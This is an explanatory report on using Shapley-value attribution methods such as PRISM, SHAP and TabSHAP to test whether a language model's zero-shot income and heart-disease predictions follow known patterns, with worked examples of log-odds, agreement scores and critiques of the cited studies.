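# Comparing a language model's income and heart-disease predictions with known patterns

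## How a language model predicts from a row of a table

A large language model is a program that learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how text continues. Much of that text concerns jobs, pay, illness and medical tests, so a model can use a few facts in a prompt to estimate how likely someone is to have a high income or heart disease, even if nobody trained it on a table of such cases. Researchers can then work out how much each fact changed the estimate and compare the result with what economists and cardiologists already know.

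Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, made up a row from typical values and gave it to a language model. The row described a 40-year-old married American with some college education but no degree, who worked 40 hours a week in sales for a private employer and had no capital gains or losses in the past year. The prompt told the model that it was an income prediction expert and that the person lived in 1994, listed these nine facts, and asked for the probability that the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model had to write a short explanation and finish with a number between 0 and 1. Over five runs, the number averaged 0.354. A similar prompt about a typical heart patient, a 53-year-old man with a normal resting electrocardiogram and no chest pain during exercise, produced an average of 0.410.

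Being married may have raised the prediction of 0.354, and not having a degree may have lowered it, but we can't tell from the prediction alone. An attribution is a number that measures how much a feature (one column of the table, such as age) changed a particular prediction. Signed methods also give the direction of the change. The best-known attribution is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over the orders in which features can be added.

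### From row to prompt

Serialisation means turning a table row into text that a language model can read. Nan and colleagues used JSON, a plain format that pairs each column name with its value. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2023) compared nine formats. The two plainest were a list of names and values and a series of short, stiff sentences ("The Age is 30. The Race is Asian-Pac-Islander."). Three others had a language model rewrite the row as prose, with poor results. One row described a never-married woman of 30 from Taiwan with a job in management. A small table-to-text model described her as one of "the executioners of the execution and management" of New York City. A larger model, T0, named her Kim and added a man who owned the house.

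Even the plain formats involve some editing of the values. Hegselmann and colleagues changed "private" to "private sector employee", and Nan and colleagues spelled out "ATA" as "Atypical Angina". A model that has read medical text can do more with "Atypical Angina" than with "ATA", so these choices affect how much of the model's knowledge a test can reveal.

A zero-shot prediction, such as the 0.354, is made from the prompt alone, with no labelled examples. In few-shot prediction, the model also gets some rows with their correct answers. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning*, put these rows in the prompt, each followed by the word "Answer" and its label, while Hegselmann and colleagues used them for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model itself. The terms vary between papers, which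 can mislead anyone comparing results. In Nan and colleagues' tables, "1shot" means one query with no labelled examples.

### Two ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a prediction is to ask for a number and read what the model writes. This works with any chatbot, but the number varies from run to run, so Nan and colleagues averaged five answers. The numbers can also be coarse. When they asked GPT-4.1-mini directly about hospital readmissions, it often gave 0.35 or 0.65 for quite different patients. Another option is to ask for a phrase on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and convert it to a number.

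The other way is to calculate the prediction from the model's probabilities for its next word, rather than from a number it writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could produce next. Hegselmann and colleagues ended their income prompt by asking whether the person earned more than 50,000 dollars per year, "Yes or no?" They then rescaled the probabilities of the two answers to add up to one. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.30 and "No" has 0.50, with the remainder spread over other words. The predicted probability of earning more than 50,000 dollars is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50), or 0.375. This figure doesn't depend on which word the model produces, but calculating it requires access to the token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

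The two methods can disagree about the same row. Nan and colleagues point out that a probability stated in generated text is not the same quantity as a token probability. In their set-up, the model writes an explanation before it states the probability, so the stated probability depends partly on that explanation. An attribution computed for one kind of probability may not hold for the other, so a study should state which kind it used.

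### Log-odds

Adding the effects of features as probabilities can give a total above 1. For example, if one feature raises a probability by 0.4 and another by 0.5, a person who started at 0.354 ends up at 1.254. Attribution studies can avoid this by working in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are p/(1−p), the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't.

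| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| 0.354 (the typical income row) | 0.55 | −0.60 |
| 0.410 (the typical heart row) | 0.69 | −0.36 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72. This raises the probability for the income row from 0.354 to 0.60, but it would raise a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. When the model writes its own numbers, the log-odds scale magnifies rounding near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by only 0.009, yet they are 2.3 apart in log-odds, a bigger gap than the one between 0.50 and 0.90.

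### The income and heart-disease data

The standard income table is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), with 48,842 people and 14 features. The features are age, type of employer, education (once as a category and once as a number), marital status, occupation, relationship to the head of the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours, native country and a survey weight. The target, or value to predict, is whether the person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. Studies often drop some columns. Nan and colleagues use nine facts that leave out sex and race, so their attributions can't show how the model would have used either.

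The repository describes the source as a 1994 census database. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced it to a supplement of the 1994 Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households run by the US Census Bureau. The paper also showed that $50,000 was a high income in 1994, when the median was $26,000. It was the 76th percentile overall and the 89th among women. In the dataset, 11,687 people, or 24%, have incomes above $50,000. Nan and colleagues' prompt gives the year, which helps keep the model from treating the person as living today, when $50,000 buys much less.

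The heart data are older and messier. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) gathers patients from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and a veterans' hospital in Long Beach, California. Most machine-learning work has used the 303 Cleveland patients and 13 of the 76 recorded attributes:

- age and sex
- type of chest pain, and whether exercise brings on angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart)
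- resting blood pressure, cholesterol and fasting blood sugar
- the resting electrocardiogram and the highest heart rate reached
- two measurements of the ST segment, a stretch of the electrocardiogram that can shift when the heart is short of blood
- the number of major vessels visible under fluoroscopy, a moving X-ray, and a test result coded as normal, fixed defect or reversible defect

The target comes from an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. A patient counts as having the disease if any major vessel has lost more than half its diameter. The original file records the disease on a scale from 0 to 4, which nearly everyone reduces to absent or present.

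Larger files also circulate. *Heart Failure Prediction Dataset* (fedesoriano, 2021), on the dataset-sharing site Kaggle, combines five sources with a total of 1,190 rows. Removing 272 duplicates left 918 patients, of whom 508 have heart disease. IEEE DataPort's *Heart Disease Dataset (Comprehensive)* keeps all 1,190 rows. Both files have only 11 features and omit the vessel count and the defect test. Another widely copied file has 1,025 rows, many of them repeats. In a thesis, Simmons (2021) reports coding errors and duplicates across several of the popular versions.

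These patients are not a sample of the public, because they had come to a hospital and doctors had reason to examine their arteries. This makes the wording of the prompt important. Hegselmann and colleagues asked whether the patient's coronary angiography shows heart disease, which matches the target. Nan and colleagues asked how likely it was that the person "will have heart disease", which reads more like a question about the future. A model could reasonably give a lower answer to the second question than to the first, even if it related every feature to the disease in the same way.

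### Scoring the predictions

Such predictions are usually scored by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Nan and colleagues tested 150 people above the income line and 150 below it, giving 22,500 pairs. Gemini-2.5-Pro, writing one number per person with no examples, had an AUC of 0.855 on income, so it ordered about 19,200 of those pairs correctly, counting a tie as half. Its AUC on heart disease was 0.812. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.795 on income and 0.799 on heart disease. Newer models have since replaced both.

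T0, the much older model that Hegselmann and colleagues used, had already reached 0.84 on income but only 0.54 on heart disease, barely above chance. They suspected that the lack of medical data in T0's training tasks and the way patients entered the dataset both contributed to the low score. The two papers used different prompts and test rows, so small gaps between their scores mean little, but the gap on heart disease isn't small. Serialisation also affected T0's income score, which was 0.84 with the stiff sentences, 0.79 with a list and 0.50 with the garbled table-to-text prose.

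AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would be the same if a model's log-odds were too high by 1 for every person. A good AUC also doesn't show that the model used the features sensibly. The model could rank people well on marital status and occupation while getting the effect of working hours backwards, which is the reason for looking at the features one by one.

### What "prior" means

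A model's learned prior is the set of associations between features and an outcome that it has before it receives any data from the task. The term covers claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim gives only a direction, such as that more schooling goes with a higher chance of earning over $50,000. A claim about strength also gives an amount. For example, if replacing "some college" with a bachelor's degree added 0.5 to the log-odds, the probability for the typical income row would rise from 0.354 to about 0.47. A model can get the direction right but the strength badly wrong, for example by making a degree count three times as much as it does in real earnings data.

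The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a full probability distribution. Under one such prior, for example, the effect of the degree is probably near 0.5 and has a 95% chance of lying between 0.2 and 0.8. The distribution also determines how quickly the expectation should change in response to evidence, because a narrow distribution takes more data to shift than a wide one.

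Comparing zero-shot predictions for rows that differ in a single feature can reveal the direction and strength of that feature's effect on the prediction. The full distribution is much harder to recover. Running the same prompt twenty times gives a spread of answers, but the spread comes from randomness in how the model generates text, and there is no reason to assume it matches any uncertainty about how much a degree affects income. When a paper reports that a model's prior agrees with domain knowledge, it is usually safest to read this as a claim about direction, perhaps with some rough information about strength.

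### Why zero-shot predictions show the prior best

With no labelled examples, a prediction can depend only on what the model learned in training and on the wording of the prompt. Labelled rows add a third influence, and a few of them can be enough to outweigh the other two. Hegselmann and colleagues shuffled the column names in the income table so that the wrong name stood beside each value. With no examples, this cut T0's AUC from 0.79 to 0.65. After fine-tuning on 16 labelled rows, the AUC was 0.83 with the right names and 0.82 with the wrong ones, and after 512 rows both were 0.88. The fine-tuned model could predict well even with the wrong names, so its accuracy was no longer evidence of what it had learned about income before fine-tuning.

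Examples in the prompt leave the model itself unchanged, but they make it harder to separate what the model already knew from what the examples taught it. For this reason, Nan and colleagues used only zero-shot prediction for their own method. In their comparison runs, the effect of examples varied with their number. Answering on the verbal scale, GPT-4.1-mini had an AUC of 0.777 on income with no examples, 0.807 with ten and 0.754 with twenty. Half of the examples were high earners, against 24% in the full dataset, which could by itself shift the model's estimate of how common a high income is. Han and colleagues tried to separate the two sources within a single prompt by telling the model to relate each feature to the outcome from general knowledge first, and only then to write rules with the help of the examples. However, the examples were already in the prompt during the first step, so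 the model may still have used them.

A zero-shot prediction still depends on more than the model's general knowledge. The prompt contains hints, such as the year 1994. Both datasets have also been public for decades, so the model could have learned some of the answers through contamination (the presence of a dataset, or of text about it, in the training data).

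## Writing down the expected patterns and scoring agreement

Researchers should write down the patterns they expect before they compute any attributions, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld listed some findings from a study of more than 600,000 soldiers, but reversed each one. As Grogan-Kaylor recounts in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*, the list said that educated men had more psychoneurotic symptoms than men with little schooling, that men from the country were in better spirits than men from cities, and that southerners stood the heat of the South Sea Islands better than northerners. Most readers can think of a reason for each of these, such as southerners having grown up in the heat, even though the southerners actually coped no better than the northerners.

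Specialists do this too. *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005) describes 40 ways a regression can produce an unexpected sign. In one, economists spend a whole seminar explaining the sign, then discover that their software had reversed the coding of the outcome. An unexpected sign at least makes people look for mistakes, but they may never find a mistake that produces the expected sign.

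Something similar happened when Nan and colleagues judged agreement for heart patients by discussing four example cases. The attribution for ST depression, which measures how far the ST segment drops, was negative for some patients and positive for another. They explain this by interactions with the patients' other features. A simpler explanation is that the sign depended on whether the patient's ST depression was above or below the reference row's value of 0.8. The attributions were −0.59 for a patient at 0.0, −0.44 at 0.2, zero at 0.7 and +0.44 at 1.5. Dividing the three nonzero attributions by the distance from 0.8 gives 0.74, 0.73 and 0.63 per unit, so the relationship is close to a straight line. If Nan and colleagues had written "above 0.8 raises the prediction, below 0.8 lowers it" in advance, they would have counted three agreements. They also don't discuss the type of chest pain,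 although it had attributions of +0.70 and +0.42 in two of the four cases.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trace such problems to a lack of hypotheses that a result could disprove. They also warn that researchers who don't quantify their findings can unintentionally cherry-pick examples. For attributions, each expectation should specify the feature, the two values to compare, the direction, the supporting evidence, and how small an attribution has to be to count as zero. Researchers can correct an expectation that turns out to rest on a mistake, as long as they report the score before and after the correction.

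### Three yardsticks

Expectations can come from the field's literature, the dataset or common belief. In this report, "known patterns" are those from the literature, which usually draws on many groups of people and several kinds of study. To find the pattern in the dataset, researchers train a conventional model on all the labels and compute its attributions in the same way as the language model's. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) does this with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. Common belief is what people without special knowledge would expect, and researchers could collect it with a short survey. Common belief matters because language models learn from everyday opinion as well as research.

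The best-known case of data conflicting with medical knowledge comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one of the programs learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, their risk is much higher than average.

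The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the team decided not to use them on patients because they assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too and couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on data from the same project, with 14,199 patients, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and they suspect that early or aggressive care explains these patterns too.

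If a language model were given this task, a positive attribution for asthma would match medical knowledge but not the data. A negative attribution would match the data, but it could reflect either learned information about intensive care or only the presence of this famous example in the training text. Neither sign is simply correct. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the pneumonia model is good for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under current care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

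It helps to record the three yardsticks in separate columns. If all three give the same sign for a feature, a match can't show which of them the model resembles. Only features on which they differ can show that, and there may be just a few. The heart-disease data could well contain some, since doctors had already selected those patients before they were added to the table.

A mismatch with the dataset can also be hard to interpret. AlMarri and colleagues tested four small open models on bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of professional licences, and found that the models' attributions had little in common with LightGBM's. But the models predicted poorly, with average AUCs between 0.53 and 0.64, and we would expect such models to differ from one trained on the labels. The comparison doesn't measure how well the models' attributions matched the finance literature.

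### Raw associations, adjusted associations and causal effects

An "effect" can mean several things, even when it is measured on a single scale. A raw association compares groups as they are. Kennedy cites a survey that asked women whether they smoked and followed them up 20 years later. The smokers were more likely to be alive, which can happen if the non-smokers were mostly older. Adding age to the regression solved the problem. This gives an adjusted association, which compares people who are alike on the other features.

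An adjusted association can still be a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed the feature. In another of Kennedy's examples, a family room appears to lower a house's price in a regression on floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and the presence of a family room. The regression holds floor area fixed, so a family room has to take space from something else, such as a dining room. But building a new 600-square-foot family room also adds 600 square feet to the house, so its causal effect may well be to raise the price.

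Adjustment also works only for features in the table. The pneumonia model used 46 features, but asthma still lowered its predicted risk because none of them recorded the care patients later received.

An attribution based on a reference row compares the model's answers to prompts that differ in one feature, so its closest counterpart is an adjusted association that holds the same listed features fixed. The two rarely match exactly. For example, Nan and colleagues' income prompt left out sex, so an estimate from the literature that also adjusts for sex measures something slightly different. The attribution measures the causal effect of changing the prompt on the model's answer. It doesn't estimate what would happen to a person whose schooling or blood pressure changed.

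The type of attribution matters too. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a simple model to predict deaths using age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index got no credit from Shapley values that ignore correlations between features when filling in the missing ones. It did get some credit when the missing features were filled in based on the known ones, because it is correlated with waist size and the other features. Shapley values of this second type partly describe the data, so they are a poor test of what the model responds to.

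### What can agree

The weakest form of agreement is on sign, but some features have no clear sign. In the pneumonia model, the risk was low for body temperatures between 36 and 40 degrees Celsius and higher outside that range, so whether a higher temperature raises the risk depends on the starting temperature. AlMarri and colleagues got a sign for each feature by correlating its values with its attributions, and called correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 neutral. This rule could label a feature with a U-shaped effect neutral even if the effect was large.

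Agreement on the order of importance is a stricter test, because the model's predictions must also reflect which features matter most. But Chen and colleagues showed that some kinds of regression pick one or two features from a correlated group and ignore the others, while other kinds spread the importance across the group. Two models trained on the same labels can therefore rank the features differently, and a language model can't match both rankings. One remedy is to add up the attributions of closely related features before ranking.

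The next thing to score is the size of each effect, measured in log-odds. A model that added up raw associations would probably get most of the signs right but overestimate many of the sizes. For example, it would count a big house three times, for its floor area, its bathrooms and its garage.

Agreement on shape means that a feature's effect changes as expected over its range. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death is flat until age 50, rises slowly until 66, climbs quickly until 90 and then levels off. Nan and colleagues' cholesterol figures show how signs can agree when the shape looks wrong. Against a reference value of 212, patients at 219, 223 and 272 had attributions of +0.29, +0.45 and +0.37, so being 60 points above the reference counted for less than being 11 points above it. With only three patients, and ten sampled comparisons behind each attribution, this could be noise or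 an effect of the patients' other features, but it isn't evidence that the model captures the right shape.

The most demanding level is interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the pneumonia data, risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. A model could get the average effect of age right and still miss this interaction.

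Weaker levels can still be useful. In *Incorporating LLM Priors into Tabular Learners*, Zhu, Stanivuk and colleagues asked a language model only for the order of categories and for correlations between features and the outcome. This information improved a simple classifier when labelled examples were scarce.

### Scoring an invented example

Suppose researchers use a language model to predict whether a house will sell for more than the local median price. They first write down an expected sign and rank for each of eight features. They then average the attributions over many houses, with each feature set higher than in the reference row.

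| Feature | Expected sign | Model's attribution (log-odds) | Expected rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | + | +0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from the centre | − | −0.40 | 2 | 3 |
| Local crime | − | −0.60 | 3 | 2 |
| Bathrooms | + | +0.35 | 4 | 4 |
| Garden size | + | +0.10 | 5 | 7 |
| Age of the house | − | +0.20 | 6 | 6 |
| Garage spaces | + | +0.25 | 7 | 5 |
| Traffic noise | − | −0.05 | 8 | 8 |

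Sign agreement is the share of features with the expected sign, here 7/8 or 87.5%. Only the age of the house is wrong.

Cohen's kappa, (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), corrects sign agreement for the agreement that would occur by chance. Half of the expected signs are positive, and so are five of the model's eight, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.5. Kappa is (0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The correction matters more when most features point the same way. If seven of the eight expected signs were positive and the model predicted a positive sign for all eight, sign agreement would still be 87.5%, but chance agreement would also be 87.5%, and kappa would be zero.

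Two other scores, Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau, compare the rankings. Both are 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Spearman's correlation is based on the differences between the ranks. The squared differences add up to 10, so with n = 8 features the correlation is 1 − 6 × 10 / (n(n² − 1)), or 0.88. Kendall's tau is based on pairs of features. The two rankings put 24 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order and 4 in opposite orders, so tau is (24 − 4) / 28, or 0.71. Because the two scores differ for the same rankings, a Spearman correlation from one paper isn't comparable with a tau from another. With only eight features, unrelated rankings will produce a Spearman correlation beyond ±0.74 nearly 5% of the time.

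### How impressive is a good score?

If each sign were a coin flip, the chance of getting all eight right would be 1/256, and the chance of getting at least seven right would be 9/256, or about 3.5%. If the possible answers are positive, negative and neutral, random guessing gets a third of the features right on average, instead of half.

AlMarri and colleagues found that, on average across four language models, the sign matched LightGBM's for 55% to 60% of features, depending on the task. The best result was 75% on loan repayment, or 9 of 12 numerical features. Coin flips would match at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time, and this was the best of twelve comparisons. The average Kendall's tau was between −0.19 and 0.15.

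The 1/256 chance assumes that the eight signs are independent, and they usually aren't. A model that has learned only that bigger houses cost more will get the signs for floor area, bathrooms, garden size and garage spaces right together. Associating bad neighbourhoods with lower prices could be enough to get both crime and noise right. The eight features then amount to about four separate guesses, and the chance of a perfect score rises to about 1/16.

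Choosing the cases by hand weakens the evidence further. If each sign were a coin flip, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of 300 test rows had all eight right, and an author looking for a clear illustration would naturally pick that row. A few cases may also leave some features untested. In Nan and colleagues' four heart patients, 22 of the 44 attributions are zero, often because the patient's value matched the reference. Fasting blood sugar matched the reference in all four, so these cases can't show whether the model gets the sign right for that feature. It is safer to choose the rows at random, report how many there are, and score only the features that differ from the reference.

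Coin flips are also a weak baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, and argues that researchers should test their findings against explicit alternatives. For the house example, one alternative is a rule that uses only the feature names and assigns a minus to any that sound unpleasant. It would get crime and noise right without using any information about house prices. If this rule also matched seven of the eight signs, the language model's 87.5% wouldn't be evidence of anything beyond word association.

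## Computing how much each feature moved the prediction

Two attribution methods can give different numbers for the same prediction, so a score for agreement with known patterns depends on the method as well as the model. Most studies of language models on tabular data use some version of the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a game's winnings among players who earned them together. In an attribution, the players are the features and the winnings are the change in the prediction.

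### The Shapley value by hand

Take an invented income predictor that uses only education and occupation. The reference row describes someone with some college education who works in sales. The person we want to explain is a manager with a bachelor's degree. The predictor gives these answers for the four possible combinations:

| Education | Occupation | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
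| Some college | Sales | −0.60 | 0.35 |
| Bachelor's | Sales | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Some college | Manager | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Bachelor's | Manager | 1.00 | 0.73 |

A degree adds 0.40 for someone in sales but 1.00 for a manager, so the credit each feature gets depends on which one we change first. If we start from the reference row and change the education first, the degree adds 0.40 and the job then adds 1.20. If we change the job first, it adds 0.60 and the degree then adds 1.00. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives 0.70 for the degree and 0.90 for the job. These add up to 1.60, the whole gap between the reference row and the manager with a degree.

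For m features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and S is a set of other features that already have the person's values. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction when features outside S are treated as absent. The sum covers every possible S, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With two features, the fraction is 1/2 for both possible sets, as in the example.

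*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions, and only this way of dividing the total meets all three. Two features that always make the same difference get equal credit, and a feature that never makes a difference gets none. The third condition, additivity, is that if we add two models' predictions together, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits for the two models.

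An exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of the m features, or 2^m predictions in total. The nine facts in Nan and colleagues' income prompt would need 512 predictions and the 11 heart features would need 2,048, so studies of language models usually use only a sample of the subsets.

### How PRISM works

Nan and colleagues call their method PRISM, short for Probability Reconstruction via Shapley Measures. The version for tables has five steps:

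1. Choose a reference row with typical values, which stand in for absent features.
2. To measure one feature, put all the features in a random order and build two rows. In both rows, features earlier in the order have the person's values and later ones have the reference values. The feature being measured has its reference value in the first row and the person's value in the second.
3. Do this for ten random orders, put the ten pairs in one table, and have the model score all 20 rows in a single query.
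4. Convert the scores to log-odds, subtract within each pair, and average the ten differences. The average is the feature's attribution.
5. After repeating this for every feature, add the attributions to the log-odds of the reference row and convert the total x back into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−x).

Nan and colleagues use a reference row to avoid blank values. They say that a model can overestimate someone's risk of a disease only because some of the information is "unknown". They use pairs of cases because they expect a model to be better at comparing two similar cases than at giving an exact probability for one, and they cite studies in which language models did better at ranking than at absolute estimates.

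In one of their examples, the task is to predict stroke for an 82-year-old woman who smokes and has high blood pressure and heart disease. The reference row is a 40-year-old man who has neither condition and never smoked. In log-odds, high blood pressure contributes +1.64, age +1.17, smoking +0.85, heart disease +0.66 and being female −0.08, and the other five features contribute zero, for a total of 4.24. The reference row has a probability of 0.01, or −4.60 in log-odds. Adding 4.24 gives −0.36, a probability of 0.41 for the woman, who did have a stroke.

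That last number depends heavily on the starting point. Elsewhere in the paper, the same reference row has a probability of 0.001, the average of five direct answers. With that starting point, the same attributions would give the woman a probability of only 0.065. Changing the starting point shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the attributions or the AUC.

For tables, the paper prompts the model for a risk score from 1 to 10 in step 3, but its formulas use probabilities, and it doesn't explain how it converts one to the other. The simplest rule would be to divide the score by ten. Between scores of 2 and 8, a one-point difference would then change the log-odds by 0.41 to 0.54. For the four loan applicants that Nan and colleagues present, 23 of the 30 nonzero attributions are about this size (0.40 to 0.55, ignoring sign). Many of them may therefore reflect little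 more than a one-point rise or fall in the score, which is enough to show the direction of a feature's effect but not to compare sizes closely.

### PRISM's accuracy

Nan and colleagues compared PRISM with direct questions on 300 test rows per dataset, half of them positive. These are the AUCs when the model wrote its direct answer as a number:

| Task and model | One direct answer | Average of five | Average of ten | PRISM (standard error) |
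|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.816 | 0.851 (0.022) |
| Income, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.876 (0.020) |
| Heart disease, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.799 | 0.807 | 0.806 | 0.816 (0.025) |
| Heart disease, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.812 | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.844 (0.022) |

PRISM is ahead in every row, but its lead over the best direct average is between 0.009 and 0.032, at most about one and a half standard errors of PRISM's AUC. All the methods scored the same 300 people, so a standard error for the difference would be more useful and might well be smaller, but the paper doesn't give one. On stroke, a single direct answer from Gemini had a higher AUC than PRISM, 0.836 against 0.826.

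Some of the gain may come from collecting more scores. With nine income features, PRISM collects 180 scores for each person, which gives it a much finer scale than one rounded answer and leaves fewer ties. Averaging five direct answers closed about two-fifths of GPT-4.1-mini's gap on income, but averaging ten did no better, so more averaging alone probably wouldn't have closed the rest. The extra scores also take time to collect. PRISM took about 93 seconds per person on the ten-feature stroke data.

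As with direct answers, a good AUC doesn't show that PRISM gives each feature the right credit.

### The reconstruction and the direct answer

The attributions in the invented example added up exactly to the gap between two predictions. Attributions always add up this way for a predictor that gives the same answer every time, but a language model usually doesn't. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows where the sum goes wrong. In the example, the prediction for a salesperson with a degree ends one step and starts the next, so it cancels out. If the program asks a language model for that prediction twice, it may get two different answers, and the difference stays in the total. Saving the first answer and reusing it keeps the sum exact.

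Even with saved answers, PRISM's probability would be a new estimate that might not match the one the model gives when asked directly. PRISM draws separate random orders for each feature, so its steps don't form complete paths from the reference row to the person. The direct answer also comes from a different prompt, which contains one row instead of 20 and asks for a probability instead of a score from 1 to 10.

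The model's direct estimate and PRISM's estimate sometimes differ widely. Nan and colleagues describe a hospital patient for whom the direct estimate of readmission within 30 days was 0.35 and PRISM's was 0.79, a gap of 1.94 in log-odds. For a football match between Manchester City and Tottenham, the direct estimate of a City win was 0.65 and PRISM's was 0.44. Both examples used a version of PRISM for text, without a reference row. The patient was readmitted and City lost, so PRISM did better both times. But its attributions can't explain the direct answers, because factors that add up to a probable readmission don't explain why the model called readmission improbable.

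Researchers who want to explain the direct answer should therefore report the gap between the reconstruction and that answer for every test row. When the gap is as big as the attributions, the attributions explain little beyond PRISM's estimate.

### Surrogate regression

Fitting a simple regression to the model's predictions for many real rows takes much less computation. Hegselmann and colleagues did this with T0's zero-shot income predictions. They turned each category into its own yes-or-no column, which made 106 features, and fitted a logistic regression to predict T0's answers. They then fitted another to people's real incomes and compared the two sets of weights.

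This surrogate regression needs only one prompt per row, and every prompt describes a real person. It also produces regression weights, which economists and epidemiologists often report. However, it gives each feature a single weight for the whole dataset. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) object in *TabSHAP* that a linear surrogate misses how the model's behavior varies from person to person.

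When a predictor contains an interaction, the weights from a linear regression on its log-odds can depend on the mix of people in the data. Suppose that a tenth of the people in the data for the invented predictor are managers, and that managers are no more likely than others to have degrees. The regression would then give the degree a weight of 0.46. If half of the people were managers, the weight would be 0.70, even though the predictor is the same. An analyst could add a term for the interaction, but would have to suspect it first. It also helps to report how well the regression reproduces the model's predictions, because if the fit is poor, the weights are little evidence of how the model uses each feature.

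The signs and ranks of the weights are safer to compare than their sizes. T0's weight for a master's degree was 4.62, against 1.46 in the regression on real incomes. T0 may have overrated the degree, but the gap could also arise because real incomes vary more than a model's answers. Real people with identical rows often have different incomes, which pulls the weights of a logistic regression towards zero, while a model can give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt.

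### SHAP with several background rows

SHAP is a popular family of methods and software for approximating Shapley values. AlMarri and colleagues used a version that starts from a background row, switches the features to the person's values one at a time, and gets a new prediction after each switch. One pass through M features takes M + 1 predictions and produces a contribution for every feature. PRISM needs two scores for each contribution.

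They also used five background rows instead of one. To get them, they sorted the data into five clusters of similar rows and took the centre of each. The cost in model calls is roughly

K × T × (M + 1) × B

for K people, T random orders, M features and B background rows. With four orders, 21 features and five background rows, this comes to 4 × 22 × 5, or 440 calls per person. By their estimate, SHAP's older kernel method would have needed about 2,205. Explaining 250 people took about 110,000 calls for each combination of model and dataset, and about 1.32 million for the whole study.

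The count of 440 calls may be too low. AlMarri and colleagues set the number of orders using a rule based on about 2M steps per order, not M + 1. At that rate, the total would be about 840 calls. Either way, four orders is a small sample, and they acknowledge that the attributions may vary with the background rows and the number of evaluations.

### TabSHAP

Chaudhary and colleagues write each row in the prompt as a string of fields such as "age:50". Their method, TabSHAP, removes a feature by deleting its whole field instead of replacing its value. For each row, it tries up to 800 subsets of the fields, including every subset with just one field missing.

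TabSHAP reads the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens instead of asking the model to write a number. It adds up the different spellings of each answer, such as "Yes" and "yes". It then compares the answer probabilities for the shortened prompt with those for the full prompt using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from zero for identical distributions to ln 2 (about 0.69) for distributions that don't overlap. The similarity is 1 − divergence / ln 2. A feature's score is the average similarity for subsets that include it, minus the average for subsets that don't. Chaudhary and colleagues describe this as a proxy for the Shapley value, since it doesn't use the weights in the Shapley formula.

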